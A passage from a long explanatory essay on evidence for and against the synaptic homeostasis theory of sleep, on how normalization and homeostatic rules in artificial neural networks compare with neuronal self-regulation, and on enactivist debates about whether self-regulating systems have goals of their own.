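### When sleep leaves synapses alone

*Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states* reports a direct test that produced evidence against SHY. The researchers tracked the sleep of juvenile rats in real time and waited until a rat had spent four hours mostly asleep or mostly awake. They then cut slices of its brain and measured miniature currents. The currents were the same size after sleep as after waking, in both the visual and the prefrontal cortex. In freely moving rats, the response of the visual cortex to input from the thalamus was also stable.

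These rats had slept less than de Vivo's mice, and results in adults may differ. Contact area is also an indirect measure of synaptic strength, whereas a miniature current is the synapse's response itself.

Sleep may instead allow neurons to lower their firing rates when they are too high. In *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano (2019) raised firing rates in young rats by closing one eye and reopening it on the fifth day, when firing in the visual cortex had recovered. On the second day after reopening, neurons fired on average 114 per cent faster than just before the eye was reopened. By the fourth day, they were within 2 per cent of that earlier average.

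Firing rates fell only during periods when the rats were mostly asleep, whereas the upward recovery that Hengen described in 2016 happened during waking. The same hours of sleep had no effect on firing in the hemisphere that served the undisturbed eye. SHY implies that an ordinary day awake produces an excess that sleep removes, but these control neurons showed no sign of that excess.

Miniature currents shrank by 9 per cent while firing roughly halved. Synaptic scaling probably contributed, but it could explain the whole fall in firing only if the network greatly amplified its effect.

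An animal's sleep history also matters. In *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish* (2024), Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues labelled the excitatory synapses of single neurons in the visual midbrain of transparent larvae and counted them repeatedly. The average neuron had 137 synapses in the morning, 153 near the end of the day and 146 the next morning. One type of neuron gained about 15 synapses by day and lost about 18 at night, as SHY predicts, but many neurons of another type gained synapses at night and lost them by day.

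Larvae normally lost synapses only in the first four hours of the night, at 1.7 an hour per neuron. When the researchers kept them awake for those hours, each neuron gained 2.8 an hour, then lost 2.2 an hour once the larvae slept. Drugs that put larvae to sleep when they had little need for sleep reduced the number of synapses only if the researchers also raised adenosine and blocked noradrenaline. The same two chemicals control Homer1a in mice, so being asleep may matter less than the chemical state that normally comes with it.

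### When sleep strengthens synapses

Clawson, Durkin and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of mice at the start and end of the light phase, when mice do most of their sleeping (*Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate*, 2018). In mice that could sleep freely, neurons with low firing rates sped up and those with high rates slowed down. Six hours of sleep deprivation blocked these changes. This suggests they weren't just extreme readings moving toward the average by chance, which would have happened in the sleep-deprived mice too.

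A general weakening of excitatory synapses should not speed up the quietest neurons, so the result looks more like each neuron being regulated toward a middle range. The type of sleep may matter. *Neuronal firing rates diverge during REM and homogenize during non-REM* links the evening-out of rates to non-REM sleep, whereas Clawson and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to REM.

Slow waves could even strengthen synapses. Under the simple Hebbian rule used earlier, the synapse between two neurons strengthens in proportion to the product of their firing rates. Suppose both neurons average 5 Hz. If they fire steadily, as in waking, the product is 25. If they fire together at 10 Hz for half the time and are silent for the other half, as in slow waves, the average product is 50, so the synapse strengthens twice as fast. But if they reach only 6 Hz in their ON periods, the average product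 is 18, and the synapse strengthens more slowly than in waking.

In *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*, Kinoshita, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found this kind of dependence in much more detailed simulations. When average firing rates were equal, Hebbian rules made synapses stronger during sleep-like than wake-like activity. They call this pattern WISE, for "wake inhibition and sleep excitation". Under anti-Hebbian rules, by which joint activity weakens a synapse, sleep-like activity weakened synapses, as SHY predicts. Differences in firing rate between sleep and waking also affected the outcome.

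The model could reconcile conflicting experiments if different synapses follow different rules, or if low noradrenaline changes the rule during sleep. It doesn't establish which rule a sleeping cortex follows, but it undermines the assumption that slow waves weaken synapses regardless of the rule.

The two sides of a synapse may also change in opposite directions. In *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density*, Ma, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared mice at the beginning and end of the light phase. In adults, spine density fell by 30 per cent in a deep layer of the somatosensory cortex but did not change significantly in the upper layers. Over the same hours, SV2A, a protein in the packets that hold transmitter, rose by 18 per cent in the neocortex and 34 per cent in the hippocampus.

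Adolescent mice showed no significant change in either measure over the light phase. After being kept awake, however, they had 14 per cent less SV2A in the neocortex and 20 per cent less in the hippocampus than after normal sleep. Brain scans of adult mice also showed less SV2A after sleep deprivation, but the level had not recovered a day later, and readings also drifted down over repeated scans in control mice. More SV2A doesn't necessarily mean stronger transmission, but a fall in spine density alone can't establish the net weakening that SHY requires.

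Sleep might regulate the behaviour of the network instead of the average strength of its synapses. *Sleep restores an optimal computational regime in cortical networks* (2024) reports continuous recordings of cortical activity in rats over 10 to 14 days. The activity gradually moved away from criticality while the rats were awake and returned towards it during sleep. Distance from criticality was a better predictor than slow-wave activity of whether a rat would soon sleep.

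This could be compatible with SHY. If learning raises the average number of spikes each spike causes from 0.98 to 1.03, past the critical value of 1, weakening every synapse by 5 per cent brings it back to 0.98. But average synaptic strength would then be an effector, and a brain could also restore criticality by adjusting inhibition.

### The pressure to sleep

If synapses don't create the need for sleep, the mitochondria of the sleep neurons might, as Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues proposed for fruit flies in 2025. These neurons fire faster when levels of reactive oxygen species (ROS) are high. While a fly is awake, its fuel supplies these mitochondria with more electrons than they need to make ATP, and the surplus grows the longer the fly stays awake.

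After a night without sleep, almost all the genes that had become more active in these neurons encoded proteins for respiration and ATP production. The same change did not occur throughout the brain. The neurons' mitochondria had also broken into smaller pieces, which rejoined after recovery sleep. The researchers then altered the mitochondria directly.

| Change in the sleep neurons | Immediate effect | Effect on sleep |
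|---|---|---|
| Proteins that let protons leak across the mitochondrial membrane | Electrons move without making ATP | Less |
| A proton pump powered by light | ATP production needs fewer electrons, so more are surplus | More |
| Forced splitting of mitochondria | Neurons become less excitable | Less |
| Forced fusion of mitochondria | Neurons become more excitable | More |

The light-driven pump provides the strongest evidence because it increased the mismatch without keeping the flies awake. Mitochondrial splitting is harder to interpret because it follows sleep loss, yet forcing it makes flies sleep less. It is probably a response to the surplus rather than the signal for sleep.

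No comparable experiments have shown that such a mismatch makes mammals sleepy. Most cortical neurons are active and use plenty of ATP during waking, so they lack the condition that causes the surplus in flies. Some neurons in the mammalian hypothalamus are quiet during waking and promote sleep, so they would be a better place to look.

### Silent periods and experience

Marcello Massimini, Tononi and colleagues published influential evidence in 2005 on how non-REM sleep might interrupt consciousness. They used a magnetic pulse to excite a small area of people's cortex through the skull and recorded the response with electrodes on the scalp. When the subjects were awake, the first response came after about 15 milliseconds, and waves of activity then spread to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep, the first response was stronger but died out quickly and did not spread.

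The connections between these areas were still there, so they must have stopped working effectively. OFF periods are a likely explanation. If neurons respond to the pulse and then fall silent, they can't pass on activity as they do during waking.

This fits Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. It fits equally well with theories in which consciousness requires the brain to broadcast information widely. Integrated information theory and SHY share an author, but neither depends on the other.

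People can be conscious while asleep, however. Those woken from REM sleep usually report a dream, and those woken from non-REM sleep often do. In 2016, Nieminen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to people's brains during non-REM sleep and then woke them. The brain's response to the pulse was shorter when people reported no experience. The spread of activity therefore seems to depend on whether a sleeper is having an experience, even within a single stage of sleep.

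OFF periods also occur in awake animals. In 2011, Vyazovskiy and colleagues kept rats awake past their usual sleep time and found that small groups of cortical neurons briefly fell silent while the animals were active with their eyes open. When this happened in the motor cortex, the rats were more likely to miss a sugar pellet they were reaching for. Some whales and birds sleep with one whole hemisphere while the other stays alert.

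If OFF periods prevent experience, they probably do so only when they disrupt particular parts of the cortex or enough of it overall, and nobody knows how much is enough.

### Could weaker synapses explain the loss?

Synapses weaken too slowly during sleep to explain why people lose consciousness. Someone can fall into dreamless sleep within minutes, whereas Diering's and de Vivo's measurements came after about four and seven hours. Also, if weaker synapses meant less experience, people should be least conscious toward morning, but that is when REM sleep and its dreams are most common. According to SHY, people also wake up with their synapses near their weakest.

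The strength that synapses gain during the day can't be enough to remove experience, because synapses should be strongest just before bedtime, when people are still conscious. But once something else allows neurons to fall silent together, strong synapses make these OFF periods more synchronous, so they might make unconsciousness deeper early in the night.

In *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025), including Tononi and Cirelli, came closer to separating the weakening of synapses from sleep itself. They kept mice awake for five hours. During the last half-hour, they used light to make neurons in one area of cortex alternate between firing and silence, as they do in non-REM sleep, while the mice stayed awake and active.

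When the mice later slept, the treated area had less slow-wave activity than the matching area in the other hemisphere. In mice examined before they could sleep, synapses on the treated side contained less GluA1. Reducing firing by a similar amount without the on-off pattern did not lower later slow-wave activity, and Cirelli told de Chassey (2026) that the pattern is what matters.

Synapses can therefore weaken without the whole animal being asleep, and probably without it being unconscious. The treated area may still have stopped contributing to the mouse's experience during those 30 minutes. A mouse whose touch cortex keeps falling silent might feel less, and it can't report the difference. But the silence would explain such a loss even if the synapses hadn't changed.

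Sleep and unconsciousness can also occur without synapses being lost or weakened. A drug can put zebrafish to sleep without synapse loss when they have little need for sleep, although it is unclear whether zebrafish have experiences. People who faint lose consciousness in seconds, long before their synapses could scale down.

A common cause explains more of the evidence. Noradrenaline falls in non-REM sleep, which lets Homer1a into synapses and makes it easier for cortical neurons to fall silent together, in what are called OFF periods. Driessen and colleagues cite an experiment in which blocking noradrenaline was enough to produce local OFF periods in awake animals. They also found that inducing OFF periods with light lowered GluA1 in awake mice, which suggests that OFF periods are a common cause too. On this view, OFF periods interrupt the spread of activity within a fraction of a second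 and weaken synapses over a longer time.

Cultured neurons can make a sleep-like correction even though they probably have no experience for sleep to interrupt. Saberi-Moghadam, Simi and colleagues exposed cultured cortical networks to a mixture of the chemicals that promote waking (*In vitro Cortical Network Firing is Homeostatically Regulated*, 2018). During recovery, the networks fired in longer and more frequent bursts, and the response increased with the dose, much as slow waves intensify after a long time awake.

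The effects on later waking are better established. In Driessen's memory test, mice explored an area with one floor texture and then had to recognise a new texture the next day. An hour of sleep deprivation after the first visit impaired their performance, but inducing OFF periods on both sides of the brain during that hour restored it. Kharas, Chelaru and colleagues (2024) report in *NREM sleep improves behavioral performance by desynchronizing cortical circuits* that macaques performed a visual task better after non-REM sleep, and link the improvement to less synchronised activity in the cortex.

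Sleep may therefore help preserve the conditions for clear waking experience, but the weakening of synapses may not be what removes experience at night. If a brain can do this maintenance one region at a time, as Driessen's mice did in part and dolphins may do with each hemisphere, it doesn't have to lose consciousness. People would then lose experience in deep sleep because so much of their cortex goes through silent periods at once.

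## Which parts of artificial networks do the same job?

Neurons keep their activity stable by adjusting their synapses and ion channels. Artificial neural networks have neither, but their activity can also grow out of control or fall to zero as they learn. Some of the methods engineers use to prevent this follow the same equations as homeostatic plasticity.

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, which is the counterpart of synaptic strength. It then adds up the results and a bias, which makes the unit easier or harder to activate. An activation function turns the sum into the unit's output. The common ReLU function outputs zero if the sum is negative and leaves a positive sum unchanged. During training, the network processes a batch of examples, and backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors. The program then changes every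 weight slightly to reduce the errors.

### Rules that limit the weights

Oja's rule, which adds a weakening term to Hebbian growth, dates from 1982. For a neuron with several inputs, each weight changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = η(xᵢy − wᵢy²).

If the output y is the weighted sum of the inputs, it follows that the sum of the squared weights, S, changes at the rate

dS/dt = 2ηy²(1 − S).

S grows when it is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1, so the rule has a set point for the neuron's total weight but not for its activity. If every input doubles, S stays at 1 and the output doubles.

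Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1. If Hebbian learning raises the first to 0.9, bringing the sum of squares back to 1 means dividing both weights by about 1.2, which gives 0.75 and 0.66. The second weight falls although nothing happened at its own synapse. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* points out that this kind of normalization prevents runaway activity but not runaway changes in individual weights, some of which typically grow large while others shrink.

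Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed a rule in the same year that does regulate activity. In the BCM rule,

dw/dt = ηxy(y − θ),

a synapse strengthens when the neuron fires faster than a threshold θ and weakens when it fires more slowly. The threshold slides with the neuron's recent activity. In one common version, it equals the average of y² divided by a target rate.

With a target of 5 Hz and a steady rate of 5 Hz, the threshold is 25/5 = 5 Hz and the synapses don't change. If the input doubles, the neuron fires at 10 Hz and the threshold rises to 100/5 = 20 Hz. The neuron is now firing below its threshold, so its synapses weaken until it fires at 5 Hz again. A neuron that responds to only a tenth of its stimuli settles at 50 Hz for those and 0 Hz for the rest, which also averages 5 Hz.

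This works only if the threshold moves faster than the weights. While the neuron fires at 10 Hz and the threshold is still near 5 Hz, its synapses strengthen, so a slow threshold causes the same instability that Zenke and Gerstner found with slow synaptic scaling.

Such rules have had modest success in engineering. *Reshaping reservoirs with unsupervised Hebbian adaptation* (Cazalets and Dambre, 2025) studies networks whose internal connections are normally random and fixed. It describes earlier results with BCM in such networks as limited and hard to reproduce. In the paper's own tests, a fixed network identified 85.9 per cent of spoken Arabic digits correctly. A rule that regulates each unit's excitability raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, and one that grows connections between units that are often active together raised it to 96.0 per cent.

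### When a unit's input doubles

Most modern networks use normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard mean or size. Batch and layer normalization share a formula:

normalized x = γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + δ

The network learns the scale γ and the shift δ, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of one unit's sums across a batch of examples. Layer normalization uses the mean and variance across all the units in a layer, for one example at a time. RMS normalization, which is common in large language models, also works across a layer but doesn't subtract the mean:

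normalized x = γ × x / √(mean of x² + ε)

Suppose a unit's sums for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, with γ at 1 and δ at 0. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so batch normalization turns the sums into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the unit's input doubles during training, the sums become 4, 8, 12 and 16. Their mean and standard deviation also double, so the normalized values stay the same.

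After training, the network normally uses a stored mean and standard deviation. The doubled sums then become −0.45, 1.34, 3.13 and 4.92. ReLU now lets through three of the four values instead of two. This change lasts as long as the input stays doubled, because the stored values no longer adapt.

For layer normalization, suppose the sums for four units are 2, 4, 6 and 8 on one example. If every unit's input doubles, the normalized values stay the same, both during training and afterwards. If only the last unit's input doubles, the sums become 2, 4, 6 and 16, which normalize to −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and 1.67. The last unit's value rises from 1.34 to 1.67. The third unit's value falls from 0.45 to −0.19, so ReLU sets it to zero even though that unit's input hasn't changed.

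A neuron that relies on synaptic scaling responds much more slowly. If it normally fires at 5 Hz and its input doubles, it first fires at 10 Hz. If scaling alone makes the correction, its excitatory synapses weaken to half their strength over about two days, and the rate returns to 5 Hz.

| Mechanism | Just after the input doubles | Two days later | Just after the input returns to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
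| Batch normalization in training | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Batch normalization with stored statistics | Higher and more variable | Higher and more variable | Normal |
| Layer normalization, whole layer doubled | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Layer normalization, one unit doubled | Slightly higher, with other units lower | The same | Normal |
| Synaptic scaling | 10 Hz | 5 Hz | 2.5 Hz, until the synapses regrow |

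Only the neuron undershoots when its input returns to normal, because it has stored a correction. A normalization layer calculates a new correction from each input without measuring the result. Engineers call this feedforward control rather than feedback control.

Fast inhibition is therefore a closer biological parallel to layer normalization than synaptic scaling is. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, which models how people listen selectively, uses layer normalization for this reason. Layer normalization also adjusts responses to the current stimulus, as sensory systems do, whereas batch normalization depends on training data.

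### Does steady activity explain the benefit?

Shen, Wang and Navlakha (2021) make the broadest case for the similarity in *A Correspondence between Normalization Strategies in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*. They compare artificial and biological normalization methods at four levels: a single neuron's activity, the weights of its synapses, a layer and a whole network. They argue that the methods are functionally equivalent because both kinds push a network toward using all its neurons equally. They also built an algorithm based on synaptic scaling, which performed competitively with existing normalization methods on several data sets.

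The algorithm is good evidence that a version of synaptic scaling can be useful in an artificial network. The claim about equal use fits the biology less well, because the more active neurons in both Hengen's rats and Slomowitz's cultures mostly stayed that way.

It is also unclear that normalization helps artificial networks by steadying their activity. Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, tested this with a penalty on activity. Such penalties usually take the form

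total loss = task loss + λ × (average activity − target)²

where the loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. The result is a compromise. Suppose the task loss is (average activity − 0.5)² and the target is 0.1. If λ is 1, activity settles at 0.3, and if λ is 9 it settles at 0.14. A stronger penalty leaves a smaller error, as with proportional control.

Eyono and colleagues avoided this compromise by training two sets of weights on different objectives. Their network had separate excitatory and inhibitory units and learned to classify small clothing images of varying brightness. The task loss trained only the excitatory weights, while the penalty trained only the inhibitory weights, pulling the mean of the excitatory activity toward 0 and its mean square toward 1.

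The inhibitory units learned to normalize the activity, but the network still performed worse than one with ordinary layer normalization. The researchers traced the difference to backpropagation. Layer normalization also transforms the error signals that pass backwards through the network, in three ways:

- It subtracts the layer's average error from each unit's error.
- It rescales the errors according to the variance of the activity.
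- It removes the part of the errors that is correlated with the activity.

When Eyono and colleagues applied all three operations to the errors, the gap closed. The subtraction alone, which would turn errors of 3, 1 and 2 into 1, −1 and 0, was enough. In this task at least, the improvement in learning did not come from steady activity. If inhibition in the brain improves learning in the same way, it must also act on whatever signals neurons learn from.

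*Biological batch normalisation* (2020) describes a rule that adjusts each unit's gain and bias to control its firing rate, much as a neuron can change the slope and threshold of its input-output curve. The rule improved learning in deep networks and substantially increased the size of the error gradients, which determine how far each weight changes.

### Feedback with a target

The closest counterparts of homeostatic plasticity are rules that measure a unit's own output and change something until it reaches a target. Not every adjustable threshold does this. Spiking networks, whose units communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, often use a threshold that rises after each spike and then decays:

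dθ/dt = −(θ − θ₀)/τ, with θ increasing by a at each spike

At a steady firing rate r, the threshold averages aτr above its resting value θ₀. Suppose a is 0.1, τ is 10 seconds, and each unit of extra threshold lowers the firing rate by 1 Hz. An input that would otherwise make the unit fire at 10 Hz then makes it fire at 5 Hz, because the threshold is 5 units higher. If the input doubles, the unit fires at 10 Hz instead of 20. The higher threshold halves the increase in firing rate, but the unit has no set point.

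A small change to the rule gives the unit a fixed target firing rate. If the threshold falls by a constant 0.5 units a second, however high it is, it can hold steady only when the unit fires at 5 Hz, and any faster firing keeps raising it. This is integral control, and the threshold acts like the molecule in O'Leary's proposal that breaks down at a fixed rate.

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, uses this kind of rule in ordinary, non-spiking networks. After each batch, the program updates every unit's threshold:

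θ ← θ + 0.01 × (share of examples that activated the unit − 0.12)

A unit that responds to 24 per cent of examples has its threshold raised by 0.0012 per batch until it responds to 12 per cent. This is Miller and Cannon's equation in discrete steps, with the sign reversed because raising a threshold reduces activity. Leon also limits the threshold to between −2 and 2, which keeps it from growing indefinitely if the unit can't reach its target.

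Leon tested seven biologically inspired mechanisms on tasks in which networks memorize their training examples long before they can handle new ones. Homeostasis gave the largest and most consistent improvement.

*Mirrored STDP Implements Autoencoder Learning in a Network of Spiking Neurons* uses a method closer to synaptic scaling itself. The method keeps a running average of how often each unit fires, compares it with a target, and corrects the unit's incoming weights. In experiments with patches of natural images, the correction multiplied all of these weights by the same factor. With handwritten digits, it added the same amount to each weight, which has much the same effect as moving the unit's threshold.

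Some large language models use a similar rule for whole groups of units, known as experts. A router sends each token, which is a word or part of one, to a few of these experts. Experts that receive more tokens get more training, so the router may favour them even more, in a self-reinforcing process like Hebbian growth. The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this in its V3 model in 2024 by giving each expert a bias that the router adds to that expert's score:

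bias ← bias + u × sign(average load − this expert's load)

Suppose eight experts share 800 tokens, with one expert per token, so the average load is 100. The method lowers an expert's bias by u if it receives 160 tokens and raises it by u if it receives 40. The step is always u, however large the imbalance. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, not how much their outputs count.

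### Networks that have to keep learning

*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) applies the same kind of fixed step to individual units, to keep networks from gradually losing their ability to learn new tasks. A ReLU unit that never responds outputs zero and receives no error signal, so training can't reactivate it. A unit that responds to everything only passes on its weighted sum, which adds little to what the network can compute.

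The program keeps a running average of the share of inputs that activate each unit, over roughly the last 100 batches. It raises an offset in the unit's sum by 0.001 per batch if the average is below the target range, and lowers it by the same amount if the average is above the range.

Robine and colleagues trained one network on 2,000 tasks in turn, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. They trained another to recognise a growing set of classes, up to 100. Both networks already used batch normalization and weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights.

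| Addition to the network | Accuracy on the last 100 image pairs | Accuracy late in the growing set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 74.4% |
| Resetting underused units | 89.3% | 76.7% |
| Target range of 5–95% | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Target range of 40–60% | 89.5% | 77.7% |
| Target of 50% | 89.8% | 78.0% |

A network trained from scratch at each stage reached 76.6 per cent on the growing set, so regulation did more than preserve the ability to learn. The gain on the image pairs is small but reliable. All the methods faced the same ten sequences of tasks, and the regulated network did better by an average of 0.99 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.05.

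However, the most accurate network on the image pairs did not have this control. It used layer normalization with no learned scale or shift and reached 91.2 per cent accuracy, although its units' activation rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Imposing the 50 per cent target on this network lowered its accuracy to 90.7 per cent, so equal use of all units is not always best, even in artificial networks.

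The offset also competed with the biases that the network learned, and those biases grew, which resembles windup.

*Plug-and-Play Homeostatic Spark* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that regulates whole layers of spiking networks. A layer that fires more than the average layer has its threshold raised, and neighbouring layers share part of the correction. The rule compares layers only with one another, so it would not respond if every layer's firing rate doubled. A slower control raises all the thresholds when overall activity is high and learning has stalled.

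The method improved accuracy in all 48 comparisons across different networks, training methods and types of image, by 0.30 to 2.35 percentage points after 50 passes through the data. The rule includes a term that pulls each layer's correction back toward a baseline, which should leave some differences between layers uncorrected. Removing this term reduced the benefit in every comparison, so complete correction was apparently not ideal here either.

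*Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (Hakim, 2026) combines four controls that work at different speeds, in response to the argument that synaptic scaling is too slow to stabilise Hebbian learning by itself. The fastest works over about 5 milliseconds and reduces very high activations by 5 per cent. The second adjusts a simulated calcium level over about 2 seconds. The third works over about 5 minutes and multiplies weights by 0.996 or 1.004, and the slowest works over an hour or more and multiplies them by 0.999.

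If the third control acted every five minutes, it would halve the weights in 173 steps, or about 14 hours, which is comparable to the speed of synaptic scaling. The slowest control is meant to represent the growth and loss of synapses, but it multiplies every weight by 0.999, which is closer to ordinary weight decay. Hakim reports better accuracy and recovery from disturbances on molecular, graph and image tasks. These results are stronger evidence for using several controls together than for the biological interpretation of each one.

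An artificial network can also have a set point for its population without having one for each unit. In *Continuous-Time Homeostatic Dynamics for Reentrant Inference Models*, Chae (2025) multiplies a network's feedback by 1/(1 + β(r² − 1)), where r is the square root of the sum of the squared activities. If β is 0.5, the feedback is multiplied by 0.4 when r is 2 and by 1.6 when r is 0.5. Two units with activities of 1 and 0 give the same r as two with 0.6 and 0.8, so individual units can change while the population stays at its target, as in Slomowitz's cultures.

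### Where the likeness ends

| | Neuron with synaptic scaling | Batch normalization | Unit with Robine's offset | Expert in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Firing, voltage or synaptic input | Mean and variance of a unit's sums | Share of inputs that activate the unit | Number of tokens |
| What measures it | Calcium and other signals, mostly in the cell | The program | The program | The program |
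| Over what time | Hours to days | One batch | About 100 batches | One training step |
| What sets the target | Evolution, development and the cell's own chemistry | The formula, with a learned scale and shift | The engineer | The average load |
| After training | No separate phase | Stored values | Offset fixed | Bias fixed |
| If control fails | Abnormal firing, and possible damage from overactivity | Unstable or slower learning | A unit that is always on or always off | Idle and overloaded experts |

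The mathematics of feedback is the same whether an integral controller adjusts receptors or a number in a computer's memory.

Neurons and artificial networks differ more in how they measure activity. A neuron senses its activity indirectly, through signals such as calcium, which can be misleading, whereas a program counts how often a unit was active. The program's target can still be wrong, as when the 50 per cent rule made Robine's best network worse.

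Robine and colleagues chose their target range by comparing the network's accuracy across several ranges, so the target served the task they had set. Some artificial targets come from the network itself, such as the average activity of Chen's layers, but the engineer still decides that the layers should have similar activity. A neuron's set point also has outside causes, including its genes, but it depends on the cell's chemistry too, and blocking a single mitochondrial enzyme can move it.

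Failure also has different consequences in artificial networks. By the end of the growing-set experiment, half of the units in Robine and colleagues' unregulated network were nearly inactive. They received no error signals, so weight decay kept shrinking their weights. This is a little like the wasting of an unused cell, but the units needed nothing to stay in the network. On ordinary hardware, an inactive unit uses about as much computation as an active one. The "activity energy" in Chen and colleagues' method is an average firing rate, not a measurement of energy.

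Cultured neurons can survive two days without firing, but only if they keep making ATP and pumping out ions. A silent ReLU unit can stay in a stored file indefinitely, and a programmer can reactivate it by resetting its weights.

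## Does self-regulation give a system goals of its own?

Enactivists, who think of the mind as something living bodies do as they deal with their surroundings, argue that a living thing has goals of its own because it stops existing if it fails to regulate itself. A unit in an artificial network continues to exist even if it misses its target activity.

Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, opposed the view, customary since Immanuel Kant, that an observer reads purposes into organisms. In outline, the enactivist argument has four steps:

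1. A living system continually produces the components and boundary that make it up, which is called autopoiesis.
2. The system is precarious, meaning that it would break down if this activity stopped.
3. Some conditions therefore keep it going, and others would end it.
4. So some conditions are good or bad for the system itself, whatever an observer thinks of them.

The conclusion is that the system has norms of its own (intrinsic normativity). Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents* that a knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, but that Kant thought the parts of an organism are means and ends for one another.

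A cell membrane, for example, pumps substances in and out, which keeps their concentrations at levels the cell's chemistry needs, and that chemistry builds the membrane. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, conclude that the pumping can go right or wrong for the cell, because the cell's existence depends on it. A thermostat's existence doesn't depend on the temperature it maintains, so they attribute its goal to the people who use it.

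### Why staying alive is too coarse

In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactivist who also worked with simulated robots, argued that autopoiesis alone isn't enough to show that a system has goals of its own, because it only distinguishes being alive from being dead.

Suppose two bacteria each have 14 units of fuel and die if they fall below 10. One is moving toward sugar and gaining a unit an hour, while the other is moving away and losing one. Both are still producing themselves, so by the standard of autopoiesis they are doing equally well. By that standard, the second bacterium fails only when it dies, and by then nothing can be good or bad for it.

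Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its states and its relation to its environment in at least some circumstances. In his definition, when those states come close enough to the limit of viability, the system must distinguish tendencies that lead toward the limit from those that lead away from it, and act accordingly. It must turn the dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or at least bring them closer to being safe, so that it doesn't cross the limit. The second bacterium would do this if it detected its loss of fuel and turned back toward the sugar.

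Barandiaran and Moreno also require that the part of the system that detects and corrects a dangerous tendency be able to vary somewhat independently of the processes it regulates. A candle flame can survive a slight draught, but it has no way of responding to one. A very simple cell might stay stable because its reactions happen to balance, with no separate part regulating them.

The gut bacterium *E. coli* does have a separate regulator. It normally lives on glucose and keeps its genes for digesting lactose switched off. When glucose runs out and lactose is available, it switches these genes on. The genes are not part of the chemistry they redirect, so the cell can change from one way of living to another. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects, has lost most of its regulatory machinery because its host keeps conditions nearly constant. Barandiaran and Moreno consider it alive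 but not adaptive.

They argue that good and bad are more than an observer's description of an adaptive system, because the system itself detects the difference and responds to it. But machines can also detect and correct deviations.

### Machines that rewire themselves

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built such a machine, the homeostat, in the late 1940s. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side and send current to the other units. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in that unit stepped through 25 random settings until the magnet stayed within range. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection, the machine could become unstable, and the switches would then move until they reached a combination that made it stable again with the connection reversed.

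Ashby called this ultrastability. Williams, who simulated the homeostat, studied it alongside the regulation of activity in neurons as two cases of homeostatic adaptation.

Di Paolo gave simulated robots a similar ability in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). Each robot had two light sensors, two motors and a small network of model neurons. When a neuron's activity went out of bounds, a local rule changed its connections until its activity was back in bounds. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to select robots that approached a long series of lights while keeping their neurons in bounds.

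He then swapped the robots' left and right vision. At first they moved away from the lights. Their connections changed, and eventually they approached the lights again, although they had not been evolved to cope with inverted vision.

The rule that changed the connections contained nothing about light. It worked because Di Paolo had selected robots whose neurons stayed in bounds while the robots approached lights, so once a network's neurons were back in bounds, the robot was likely to approach lights again. In principle, the neurons could also have settled in bounds while the robot drove in circles.

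Stolting and Beer (2025), in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, investigated when this kind of local regulation preserves what a circuit does. They produced 100 model networks whose neurons burst in the same order as those in the crab's pyloric circuit. In each network, they put two properties under homeostatic control, using only the average activity of the neuron concerned, which does not show when that neuron fires relative to the others. They then searched ten times per network for a target range and an averaging time that would restore the bursting order after a disturbance.

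The regulation succeeded in some networks, failed in others, and in others worked only after certain disturbances. It succeeded when, among the circuits it could reach, only those with the right order produced the target activity.

Suppose a disturbed circuit can reach four settings, in which a neuron is active 20, 40, 50 and 70 per cent of the time, and only the middle two produce the right order. A target range of 35 to 55 per cent will always restore the order. But if a fifth setting gives 45 per cent activity and the wrong order, the neuron may stop there, within its target range but with the circuit still failing. Stolting and Beer therefore point out that successful regulation depends on which disturbances a circuit is likely to meet. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* suggests that this could explain why some animals recover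 better than others.

The robot's recovery is therefore weak evidence that it had a goal of reaching light. Its neurons corrected their own activity, and simulated evolution had selected networks in which this correction also produced light-seeking. The bounds on neural activity were also part of the design, and exceeding them did not harm a neuron.

By the standard Di Paolo set in 2005, a system has values of its own only if it is adaptive and also produces itself (autopoiesis). The robot doesn't produce itself, so it doesn't meet this standard. Di Paolo returned to these models in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), where he defined a system's identity by its autonomy, meaning that its processes form a closed network. He also discussed whether habits could have this kind of identity, beyond the organism's.

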